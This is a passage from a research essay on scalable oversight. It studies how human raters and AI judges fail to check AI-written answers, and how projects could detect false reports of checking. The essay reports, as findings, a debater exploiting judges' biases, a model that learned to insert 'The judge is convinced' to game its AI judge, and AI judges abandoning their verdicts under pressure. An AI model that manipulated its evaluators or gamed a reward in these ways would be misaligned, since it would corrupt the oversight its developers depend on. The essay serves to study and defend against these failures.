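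Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to "wash out" during training, but they worry about systematic ones. Raters who approve polished claims without checking them are likely to make systematic errors, for the reasons given in the previous section. In the proposed scheme, a model imitates the human judges so that people don't have to rule on every debate. If the judges habitually skip some kinds of check, the model will probably reproduce their verdicts, as a reward model would.

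When a question is decomposed, someone has to check each sub-answer and how they fit together. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the human initially has to combine the sub-answers. In the bakers example, the sub-questions might be whether the article exists, whether it says what the answer claims, and whether that would explain the stamps. A rater could check the first two properly and never consider the third. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some of the invalid arguments, but their judgments of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

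### How missed checks add up

Suppose a full review takes ten checks, and the reviewer makes each one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Then

P(all ten checks made) = 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

If a reviewer this diligent always signed "all ten checked", the statement would be false 65% of the time. To complete all ten checks in 95% of reviews, the reviewer would have to make each check about 99.5% of the time.

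The 35% figure assumes that reviewers skip each check independently of the others. If nine reviewers in ten make every check and the tenth makes none, the average is still 0.9 per check, but 90% of reviews are complete. If every reviewer skips exactly one of the ten checks, the average is also 0.9, but no review is complete. Most participants whose browsing Yazan and colleagues logged checked either every question or none, which suggests that omissions cluster by person.

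An incomplete review can still catch an error. If one sub-answer in ten is wrong, this reviewer will check it 90% of the time. How much a gap matters therefore depends on the protocol:

- **Decomposition** needs every check if the reviewer is to vouch for the whole answer, since the error may be in the one sub-answer nobody looked at.
- **Debate that ends in one disputed step** needs only one check, but has no second check to make up for it if the judge skips it.
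- **Critique** tolerates gaps if an answer has several flaws and any one of them is enough to reject it. With three flaws and a 0.9 chance of confirming each, the reviewer misses all three only once in a thousand reviews.
- **Repeated random checks** tolerate gaps well, as long as someone knows how many gaps there are.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc analyse random checks in detail. Their main example is an organiser who checks an AI-written conference schedule by drawing requirements at random, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. Let q be the chance that a false claim passes a check done properly, and c the chance that the person does the check properly. In the worst case, a check that isn't done properly always comes out as a pass, which gives

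chance that a false claim passes one check = 1 − c × (1 − q)

A reviewer who skips a check but records a pass produces this worst case. The chances multiply over repeated checks. The figures below assume that a proper check exposes a false claim half the time (q = 0.5).

| Share of recorded checks really made (c) | Chance that a false claim gets five passes | Passes needed to bring this below 5% |
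|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 5 |
| 90% | 5.03% | 6 |
| 50% | 24% | 11 |
| 20% | 59% | 29 |

If reviewers skip half of their checks and a project believes their reports, it will stop at five passes and put the risk at 3% when it is really 24%. If the project knew about the skipped checks, it could ask for eleven passes instead. The formula also requires the reviewer to have at least some fixed chance of making each check, whatever happened before, so extra passes add nothing if a reviewer has stopped checking altogether.

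Splitting up a review can make each part easier to do properly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc compare two ways of checking the product of two matrices (grids of numbers) with the same total effort. Multiplying the matrices again would expose any error, but they assume that a person does this correctly only 93.8% of the time, so a wrong product could get through 6.2% of the time. Five quick randomised tests, each of which catches a wrong product at least half the time, reduce that to 3.3%. However, a correct product then has more chances to fail, so its guaranteed acceptance rate falls from 93.8% to 91.1%. The reliability figures are assumptions, and if people found the full multiplication a little easier, it would catch errors about as well as the five tests and accept more of the correct products.

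### Experiments with people judging debates

It is easier to measure whether people judge better after a debate than whether they check anything. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people through Prolific for five versions of an experiment on little-known topics in science and technology, such as mirror life. About half started with a false general belief about their topic. In the basic version, each person chose between two statements, read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

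Among judges who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which was as likely to be false as true, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The debate group started lower, so part of its gain could be luck, and its judges were still wrong 42% of the time after the debate. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve their accuracy further.

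*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment on COVID-19 claims, in which accuracy rose 6.9% after debate and fell 1.3% after a single adviser. More capable advisers may reduce accuracy further. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. A critic that explains its verdict well resembles a single adviser, unless the rater checks its claims.

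In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater's arguments exploited a known bias in human judgment. Judges who decided on the basis of inconsistencies in the debate sided with that debater in 2 cases out of 8, compared with 119 out of 188 (63%) for everyone else. Looking for contradictions is a real check that requires only the transcript, and it may have protected these judges, though eight is a very small sample. Sensing a bias didn't help, since judges whose written explanations alluded to one sided with that debater about as often as the others did (8 out of 13). Of 194 explanations, 162 mentioned neither a bias nor a flaw in the reasoning.

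### Experiments with AI help in checking facts

The kind of help people got mattered a great deal in an experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), whose task resembles rating work more closely than a debate does. The researchers showed 162 people AI-generated answers about three science articles, such as where a study took place, and asked whether each answer was correct. They had inserted plausible errors, so on average 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another could open the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third could open an explanation written by an AI system.

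| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Answers accepted | 72% | 65% | 87% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The last two rows are calculated from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The small differences in overall accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant. But people with the AI explanation caught only about half as many wrong answers as the others, which they offset by accepting nearly all the right ones.

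These participants had also opened the material. Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which a participant had barely looked at it, and replaced participants who did this repeatedly. A rater in the explanation group who ticked "supporting information checked" would usually have been telling the truth, but would still have missed most of the errors. The explanations were unusually misleading, though. The researchers told participants that a different AI would say whether each answer was correct, but had instructed that AI to justify the answer it was given, which it sometimes disputed anyway. An AI instructed to critique the answers honestly would probably have done better.

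Google DeepMind researchers found the same pattern when they gave people an AI assistant for verifying facts. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report that people relied too much on the assistant when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. They also got better results by using the AI's confidence to decide how to combine its ratings with people's than by using either set of ratings alone. This approach would leave people with more of the difficult items, if the AI's confidence is a good guide to where it goes wrong.

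Showing more of the AI's reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people worked on ten logic problems with an AI system that was right on five of them. People who saw only its answers solved 6.18 on average, and people who also saw summaries of its reasoning solved 6.11, even though the summaries raised trust from 3.61 to 3.83 on a five-point scale. A third group read the full reasoning first and solved only 5.46, but they used a different model and had to press a button to see its answer, so the length of the reasoning may not be the cause.

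Everyone overestimated their performance. The group with summaries thought they had solved about eight problems, and people's estimates were at best weakly related to their scores in every group. An assisted rater who feels that an answer has been thoroughly examined may be equally mistaken about who examined it and how well.

### Borrowed checks

A rater who works with an AI assistant may later remember the assistant's check as their own. If the assistant searches for an article about bakers while the rater watches, the rater may remember the results an hour later but forget who ran the search.

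This hypothesis seems not to have been tested directly on raters, but it is based on research on related mistakes. Fernandes and colleagues cite evidence that people often credit themselves with information that came from elsewhere, and that users can mistake an AI system's competence for their own. The observation inflation that Neszmélyi and Pfister studied with an artificial agent also fits the hypothesis, though people claimed as their own nearly as many actions they had only read about.

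People who check claims both with AI and by hand should be more likely to confuse the AI's checks with their own. Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, watched 22 people check statistical claims in an article with both AI and manual tools. Some asked the AI first and then confirmed its conclusion by hand, some did the reverse, and others used both side by side. Someone who has confirmed eight of ten AI verdicts by hand could reasonably believe they confirmed all ten. The researchers logged what people did with each tool, so a similar study could ask participants afterwards which claims they had checked themselves and compare their answers with the logs.

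If raters do report the assistant's checks as their own, a project will count one check as two. Suppose the assistant catches 80% of errors, and a rater who checks independently also catches 80%. Together they miss 4%. If the rater is only remembering the assistant's check, they miss 20%, but the record is the same in both cases. This kind of false report is hard to notice because the rater's "sources checked" might be true in the sense that the assistant checked them.

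### AI judges in place of raters

Some of these problems would disappear if AI systems did the judging too. Their knowledge is a strong argument for using them. In the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 picked the right statement 85% of the time before reading any debate, and Gemini 3 Flash 93%, while people reached 58% after reading one. The people had been chosen for their lack of expertise, but scalable oversight is meant to help judges who lack expertise. On COVID-19 claims, AI judges playing particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

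But an AI judge may also accept a false account of its own judgment. *Aligning to Illusions*, by Wenbin Wu, includes a version of the swap experiment with fifteen models. Each model chose between two responses and explained its choice. It was then congratulated on preferring the other response and asked what made that one better. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of 200 trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. Models were more likely to accept it when their original choice disagreed with the human label.

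These figures are not directly comparable with the 91% of swaps that people let pass, though they look far better. The model's first answer was still in the conversation, so it could detect the false statement by rereading, while people had to rely on memory. When Wu made the task harder by having models give only a letter as their first answer, without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, including from 1.5% to 51.7% in DeepSeek-R1. Wu concludes that detection relies on shallow text matching. That may be true of those four, but six models remained nearly perfect without their reasons, and one other model did better.

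Pressure had a much larger effect. When the next message correctly stated the model's choice but argued that the other response was much better and asked it to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. The median covers thirteen models because a coding error invalidated the test for two others. Changing a choice is different from misremembering it, and can be reasonable when the comparison is close, but a judge that does so this often isn't holding to its judgment.

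Nobody normally argues with an AI judge while it labels data, but the answers it reads may contain arguments meant to sway it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model that argued its case to an AI judge without an opponent learned to insert remarks such as "The judge is convinced". With an opponent and a chance to reply, a weakened judge was nearly as accurate as a normal judge with an opponent alone. Debate can therefore make up for some of an AI judge's weakness, but Carro and colleagues found that it helped only some AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

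Newer models have since replaced those Wu tested, such as GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the percentages are weak evidence about the judges that laboratories use in December 2026. The newer debate experiments don't repeat the test with false statements. Wu's models also had no sources to open, so the experiment can't show how often an AI judge reports a search it never ran.

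Using several AI judges doesn't guarantee independent opinions. *SLMJury* (2026) tested panels of small models and found that the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for its best single member, because the top judges made most of the same mistakes. Discussion can also favour the wrong answer. In panels of seven copies of one model, Carro and colleagues found that judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. When the panel contained different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, so using different models seems to matter more than adding judges.

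### Tool logs and automatic tests

The best argument for AI judges is that other people can verify what they checked. When an AI judge searches the web or runs code, the software around it can record every page it requested and every test result. If the judge writes "source confirmed" but the log contains no search, a simple program can flag the contradiction, and it can run this check on every item. Projects can log human raters too, but those logs miss checks made outside the logged software, and detailed monitoring raises privacy concerns that don't apply to a program.

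This argument applies to the log, not to what the judge writes about its own reasoning. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc cite research showing that a model's explanation may leave out what influenced its answer. An AI judge's statement that it weighed the evidence carefully therefore deserves no more trust than the same statement from a human rater.

For some tasks, the record can include the verdict itself. A test program shows whether code gives the expected output, and proof assistant software checks whether each step of a formal proof is valid. These results don't depend on what any judge believes or remembers. Someone still has to check that the tests cover what the user asked for, or that the formal theorem says the same thing as the original claim. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc point out that the theorem may not match the claim.

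A log also can't show that the judge understood what it opened. If the answer about bakers had cited a real article that says something else, the log would still show a successful search and the page's text. A person could look for such errors by rechecking a random sample. If the judge misreads 5% of its sources, and a proper recheck always reveals a misreading, rechecking 60 items gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the person skips half of those rechecks at random but signs off on all of them, the chance falls to about 78%.

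## Detecting unverified approvals and measuring confabulation

If the only goal is better labels, it is enough to find the approvals that raters gave without checking, and most quality controls do only that. Measuring confabulation also requires evidence of what the raters believed when they reported having checked.

### Planted errors

The catch rate on planted errors can't by itself separate skipped checks from failed ones, but a project can separate them by measuring two other rates first. One group of raters judges the faulty answers while a supervisor makes sure they check everything, which gives d, the catch rate with checks. Another group judges them without opening anything, which gives s, the rate at which people reject the faulty answer anyway. If raters check a share f of items in ordinary work, the catch rate there is

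c = f × d + (1 − f) × s

and therefore

f = (c − s) / (d − s)

Suppose d is 90%, s is 15% and raters catch 45% of the planted errors in ordinary work. Then f is 0.30 / 0.75, or 40%. If raters claim a check in 95% of approvals, at most 40 of every 95 claims can be true, so at least 58% are false. The share is 58% if raters claim every check they make. This assumes raters approve checked and unchecked answers about equally often. Where ordinary answers contain many errors, raters who check will reject more answers, so an even smaller share of approvals will follow a check.

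With 100 planted errors, the 95% margin on f is about 13 percentage points, even if d and s are known exactly. The share of false claims could be anywhere from 44% to 72%. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 680 planted errors. For a single rater who sees ten planted errors, the margin is 41 points, so the method can describe a project but can't justify accusing an individual rater.

Raters in this example approve 55 of the 100 planted errors. In 51 of those cases they skip the check, and in the other 4 they check but miss the error. A researcher looking for false reports to ask about will therefore find them much faster among approved planted errors than among ordinary approvals.

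*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets out what makes a good planted item for preference raters. The right answer must be nearly certain, because people can reasonably disagree about most pairs, and the item must look like the rest of the work. In the paper's experiments on Prolific, such items revealed raters' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which tell people which option to pick. To measure whether raters check, an item must also contain an error that is hard to spot without checking. If 60% of raters reject the faulty answer without checking, the margin on f in the example grows from 13 points to 29.

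Raters can learn to recognise planted items. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that workers flag these items when a small pool of them is reused. Testing raters only at the start doesn't guarantee careful work later. *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024) describes a project that required workers to answer six of seven test questions correctly before labelling errors in summaries. Most of those who then took part in an open round were still careless, so the researchers added one known-answer item for every four summaries.

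*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a variant that takes less work because it needs no planted mistakes. Two models of known unequal quality answer the same prompt, and the people running the project trust raters more if they tend to prefer the better model. But the weaker model sometimes writes the better answer, and a rater can often recognise the stronger model by its style. This method is therefore better at finding raters who click at random than raters who read the answers but don't check them.

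### Why rare errors are easy to miss

The estimate of f depends on a value of d that may not hold in ordinary work, because people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for a target. Their miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

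Experts also miss more when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The two settings differed in other ways, but motivation is unlikely to explain the gap, since the radiologists missed more when they thought they were reading real patients' scans.

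Suppose a project measures d as 90% in a training session full of errors, but raters who check in ordinary work catch only 70% of errors. The same catch rate of 45% then means that raters check 55% of items, not 40%, and the minimum share of false claims is 43%, not 58%. By using the training figure, the project would have accused honest checkers of skipping. It should measure d with errors about as rare as in the real work, which takes many more items.

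The comparison with image search fits some checks better than others. Finding the one sentence in a long source that contradicts an answer is much like looking for a faint shape in a scan, but a rater who looks for the article about medieval bakers will almost certainly notice that it's missing.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that people often respond too quickly and catch the mistake if they can correct their last response. If the same is true of raters, a button for reopening the previous item would be a simple improvement. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the misses to mind wandering in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on an experiment with 60 people. A rater whose mind wandered while a source was on the screen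 could truthfully report opening it without knowing anything about its contents.

Planted errors also change the behaviour they measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the displays contained a T. Adding 50 known targets, with feedback after each, helped the students find more of the ordinary ones. When there were two kinds of target, the students improved mainly at finding the kind that was more common among the added ones. A project that plants only dead citations may therefore train its raters to look for dead citations, then wrongly conclude that they check everything when they still miss misquotations.

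Airports already use this method. Their screening software inserts fake weapons into images of real bags, and screeners who miss too many have to retrain. But the method isn't always the best use of people's time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people read every scan.

### Records of what raters did

A process trace covers every item and shows which approvals have no recorded check, while a planted error gives no information about the items around it.

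Some approvals with no recorded check will still have been checked. The rater may have used a phone, asked a colleague or looked up the same article the day before. These unrecorded checks matter most when raters are diligent. Suppose raters check 90% of items and the log captures 95% of those checks. Of every 1,000 items, 145 will have no recorded check, but raters will have checked 45 of those. A supervisor who treated every missing record as a false report would be wrong in 31% of cases.

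Records of reading are harder to interpret than records of clicks. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams to estimate where people were looking as they judged AI answers. Mouse movements matched people's gaze closely on medium and long answers, which they had to scroll, but only weakly on short ones. So someone could read a short answer in full and still appear from the mouse log to have ignored it. *Tracing How Annotators Think* avoids this problem with its blurred text, and suggests flagging judgments made after abnormally fast reading.

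A recorded visit doesn't prove that the rater took anything in. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists never looked at the area around more than a third of the cancers they missed. They presumably looked at the area around the rest and still didn't see them. Raters can also make a log look thorough by opening every link and closing it again. If the project requires 20 seconds on each page, they can leave the page open while they do something else.

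### Approvals that carry evidence

A project can require raters to submit something that only a check would produce, rather than asking them whether they checked. To approve a citation, the rater pastes in the sentence that supports the claim, and software confirms that the sentence appears in the source. To approve code, the rater runs it inside the platform, which attaches the output. A rater who wanted to approve the answer about bakers would have nothing to paste. Because the approval doesn't go through without the evidence, this method depends little on raters' memory or honesty.

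Raters should have to supply a separate quotation for each claim. Zhang and colleagues, whose study of summaries suggested that people approve texts that are mostly right, call for more carefully structured rating tasks. Asking for one quotation per sentence would not be enough, because they found that people had also approved some sentences that contained an unsupported part. A sentence that gives both the bakers' motive and the date of the law would therefore need two quotations.

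Some honest checks produce nothing to quote. A rater who searches three catalogues for an article and finds no trace of it has checked properly, so the form needs a place to record searches and their results. Quoted evidence can also be genuine but irrelevant. A program can confirm that the quoted sentence exists, but a person or an AI system has to judge whether it supports the claim, at least for a sample of the quotes.

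This control is expensive because it exposes so much poor work. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Mechanical Turk workers had to explain every label in writing. The researchers read all the explanations and rejected 1,163 of 2,363 submissions (49.2%), mostly because the explanation was meaningless or obviously copied. Based on the reported averages, rejected work took about 1 minute 40 seconds per item and accepted work 3 minutes. But someone who checked nothing can still write a good explanation, so a quotation or a test result is better evidence of checking.

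### Repeated items and hidden swaps

Showing a rater the same pair twice is a simple way to find people who answer at random. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who treats a share η of items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If careful judgments never change, two labels for the same pair agree with probability

η² + (1 − η²) / 2 = (1 + η²) / 2

A rater who gives the same label on 82% of repeats would then be careful 80% of the time. The method doesn't require correct answers, so it is useful for preferences, where an expert may have different tastes from the rater.

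Self-consistency is a poor test of checking, however. Someone who always prefers the longer answer and never opens a source will agree with themselves every time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend small sets of repeated items as an affordable control, but they point out that consistency checks can't detect people who consistently apply an unintended reading of the question. A rater who always takes "checked" to mean "looked right" would go undetected, for example.

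To make repeats more useful, the project could replace the invented article with a real one that supports the claim the second time, and change nothing else. Raters who look up citations should like the answer better, while those who don't will have no reason to change their minds. Some who checked both times will still give the same label because the citation didn't decide their rating, so the project should ask about accuracy separately.

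A project could also use the hidden swap as a control by occasionally showing raters the response they rejected as if they had chosen it. This would test whether they keep track of their own judgments, but not whether they checked anything. It would also misclassify raters who notice a swap but don't report it at the time. In *Aligning to Illusions*, nine participants reported no swaps when they happened but described them in the final questionnaire. Screening the written reasons wouldn't help either, because the reasons given for unreported swaps matched those for real choices in length and timing.

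Showing raters a false record of a check to see whether they accept it could create the false belief it is supposed to measure, as experiments with altered testimony suggest. Raters who discovered the deception would also have good reason to distrust every genuine log the project showed them later.

### Paying raters by comparing their answers

Peer prediction is a family of payment schemes for questions whose answers nobody can look up. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) traces it to a 2005 paper by Miller and colleagues and explains its premise that honest, informed answers should help predict other people's answers. The simplest version pays raters when they agree with another randomly chosen rater.

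Raters who skip checks can also agree with each other. Suppose the polished answer contains a hidden error and a fifth of judgments rest on a real check. With the illustrative rates used earlier for the reward model, 47% of the labels then favour the correct answer. A rater who finds the error will match a random colleague 47% of the time, while one who picks the polished answer without checking will match 53% of the time. If raters check half of the items, the rater who finds the error will match 64% of the time and the one who doesn't check 36%. So the payment encourages checking where most people would notice the error anyway, and discourages it where checking is rare.

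More elaborate schemes may do better. In the Bayesian Truth Serum, proposed by Drazen Prelec in 2004, people also predict what others will answer, and answers that turn out to be more common than predicted earn more. Suppose raters expect 5% of their colleagues to reject the answer about bakers, and 20% do. Rejection is then more common than predicted, so it pays well even though most raters approved the answer. But busy raters may not understand the rule well enough to respond to it. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) adds that payments for effort can disadvantage people who have less time or know the task less well.

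The benefit of inspecting more items also depends on how the bonus is structured. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares a single bonus for passing a quality test with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Under both, the company does worse than if it could observe quality directly. Increasing the number of inspected items from 100 to 400 reduces this loss to about a quarter of its original size when pay rises with quality, but only to about 44% with the single bonus. However, if the inspected measure is agreement or consistency, raters will work toward that, so a project that wants raters to check outputs has to measure whether they do.

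### Raters who hand the work to an AI

A rater can paste both answers into a chatbot, ask which is better and copy the reply into the form. The reason they submit may be excellent, but the chatbot may have written any claim in it that sources were checked. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for AI use among 250 people taking a five-minute online survey about drones. They flagged anyone who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, anyone who pasted something for every open question, and anyone who admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk.

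Odd questions also helped distinguish the flagged participants from the others. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of the flagged participants gave some form of "sphere", while 69% of the others said that it was round or a circle. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants named a scientist, compared with one of the others. Fast responses were not a useful warning sign, since the flagged participants tended to take longer.

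Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used AI. Someone who writes in a separate editor and pastes in the text would look suspicious, while someone who sends a chatbot a screenshot and uses its answer once or twice would go unnoticed. Preventing people from pasting didn't improve the data on Mechanical Turk. In that group, 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions, and 14% left no keystroke data, probably because they had tampered with the page.

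These participants took the survey in mid-2025, before web agents that fill in forms were widely available. When Xu and Malkin tested three such agents in February 2026, one entered text without triggering any keyboard events, so a log of typing would have been empty. But the agents reported using AI in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. Only 19 of the 46 flagged human participants said they had used AI, although the form promised that the answer would not affect their pay. Some of the other 27 may not have used it, but it is hard to believe that many had forgotten, so a promise of no penalty clearly doesn't make everyone honest.

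A rater who asks a chatbot to search for the article about bakers, and is told that it doesn't exist, has made a check of sorts. If the form offers only "checked" and "not checked", both answers are misleading. Adding the option "I asked an AI system", with a request for the link it found, would let many raters whose reports now appear false answer accurately.

### Asking raters what they remember

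A project that finds reports that seem false has to ask the raters about them. The order and wording of the questions matter, because a leading question can make a rater remember a check that never happened. Even "What happened when you looked at the citation in this answer?" assumes that the rater looked at it. It is better to ask first what the rater did with the item, and then whether they opened the source.

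The interviewer can then ask for details that someone could verify, such as what the search returned or whether the article was behind a paywall. If a rater describes the abstract of the article about bakers, the interviewer can tell that the description is false without checking a log. A rater who says that the catalogue found nothing is probably remembering a real search. Vague answers are weak evidence, because people also forget many checks they did make.

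Brewin and Andrews distinguish believing that something happened from recollecting it. Asking a conscientious rater "Do you remember opening it, or do you think you must have?" lets them admit to an inference. If most sincere false reports turn out to be inferences, a form that offers the same choice could prevent many of them.

Lie detection is the wrong way to establish whether the check took place. It relies on signs that a person is hiding something, such as nervousness, the strain of inventing a story or a reluctance to give details that others could verify. Raters who believe their own report are hiding nothing, so they will show none of these signs, except perhaps the nervousness that any accusation causes. At best, lie detection can identify lies, so it would miss a false report that the rater believes.

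A lie test combined with a log could in principle identify confabulators as people whose reports are false but seem sincere. The test would have to be very accurate. Suppose that of 100 false reports, 90 are lies and 10 are sincere, and that a test catches 70% of the lies but also wrongly flags 30% of the sincere reports. Then 27 lies and 7 sincere reports pass, so only about a fifth of the reports that pass would be confabulated.

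### An experiment that could answer the main question

Changing people's incentives to be honest separates lies from mistakes better than studying their faces or words does. Nobody seems to have run the following experiment, though each part of it has a precedent.

Two hundred experienced raters each judge 40 AI-written answers. Every answer cites a document the researchers invented and made available only on the platform, so raters can't look it up on their phones. The software logs whether each rater opened the document and reached the relevant passage. For ten randomly chosen items, raters are told on screen to judge the answer without opening the document. They have no reason to be ashamed of not checking these items, so a later claim to have checked is hard to explain as a lie. For the other 30, raters decide for themselves whether to check, under normal time pressure.

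Each judgment form has the usual "Sources checked" box. The researchers also ask, "Did you open the cited document?", with the answers "yes", "no" and "not sure" and a confidence rating. They ask this immediately for a third of the items, at the end of the shift for another third, and a week later for the rest. They assign items to these times at random because answering once can change what a person remembers later. The later questionnaires also include some items from other raters' queues. Any "yes" to these items must be false, so these answers show how readily people say yes to anything that sounds familiar.

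Half of the raters work on ordinary terms, under which claiming a check helps their quality score. The other half earn a bonus for accuracy, including accurate answers of "no". If p is the probability they give to having opened the document, and x is 1 if they did and 0 if they didn't, they receive

bonus × [1 − (x − p)²]

Under this rule, people earn the most on average by stating their real confidence. A rater who is 80% sure can expect 84% of the bonus by saying so, but only 80% by claiming certainty. A rater who knows that the document stayed closed earns the full bonus by reporting that.

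The main result is the share of unopened documents that raters say they opened. The competing explanations predict different patterns.

| Main source of false reports | Ordinary terms, asked at once | Accuracy bonus, asked at once | Accuracy bonus, asked a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| False memory | Few | Few | Many, stated with nearly as much confidence as true reports |
| Deliberate shortcuts | Many | Almost none | Some, stated with low confidence |
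| Loose use of "checked" | Many ticks in the box, but few "yes" answers to the precise question | The same | Few "yes" answers, stated with low confidence |
| No belief until someone asks | Mixed answers that depend on the wording | Many answers of "not sure" | Guesses, with similar results for items the rater never saw |

A rater who notices a wrong tick and lets it stand would behave like one who takes deliberate shortcuts, because the bonus gives both a reason to speak up. The researchers could tell them apart by having the software tick the box in advance for some items. Raters who notice wrong ticks and let them stand should then leave false ticks mainly on those items.

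Many confident false reports in the accuracy group within seconds of the judgment would surprise sceptics most, and would mean that raters confabulate checks even without time to forget. If false reports in that group stay near zero at every delay, sincere confabulation is rare, at least for checks like this one. If false reports are common but less confident than true ones, projects could routinely ask raters how confident they are and recheck the items with low-confidence reports.

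The experiment is large enough to distinguish these outcomes but not to detect small differences. If raters report checks on about 30 of their 40 items, each combination of payment and delay will contain about 1,000 reports, ten from each of 100 people. With modest clustering (a correlation of 0.1 between one person's reports), a confabulation rate of 2% would have a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it from 10% but not from 1%.

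Some false reports would remain hard to classify. A rater may click "yes" by accident, but such slips should also cause false answers of "no" about documents the rater did open, so the researchers can estimate how common they are. Raters who open a document but read the wrong paragraph need a separate category. Others may doubt that the software logs accurately, or may not care about the bonus. Because raters may come to believe their own lies, the researchers would have to classify the ticked box separately from the answer a week later. The percentages would also depend on the invented documents and the pace of the work. The rate at which raters falsely remember a check they skipped should carry over to other projects better than the overall confabulation rate, which also depends on how many checks they skip.

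### Consent and privacy

Raters can agree to hidden tests without knowing which items are tests. In the study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists gave written consent before any of the known cases appeared, and the software revealed a case as a test only when someone tried to file an abnormal result. Nobody reported recognising one before then. *Aligning to Illusions* did not explain its swaps in advance because that would have spoiled the experiment. Participants instead agreed to a general study, received a full explanation afterwards and could withdraw their data, though none did.

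Raters are less free to refuse when the person asking for their consent also assigns their work. An outside team should therefore run the experiment, pay everyone the same base rate and give the employer only group results. Otherwise, a rater who honestly answers "no" 15 times gives the company a reason to stop sending them tasks. This would be unfair and would also ruin the data, since the accuracy bonus works only if honest answers can't hurt raters in other ways.

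Logs can reveal more than whether someone opened a document. *Tracing How Annotators Think* notes that records of mouse movements could identify people, and Chang and colleagues correctly predicted which of two answers a person preferred 64% of the time when they included mouse and gaze data, compared with about 55% from the text alone. The experiment would need to record only when each document opened and closed and how far the rater scrolled, without using webcams or recording anything outside the task window. The researchers could delete the link between these records and raters' names after collecting the last questionnaire.
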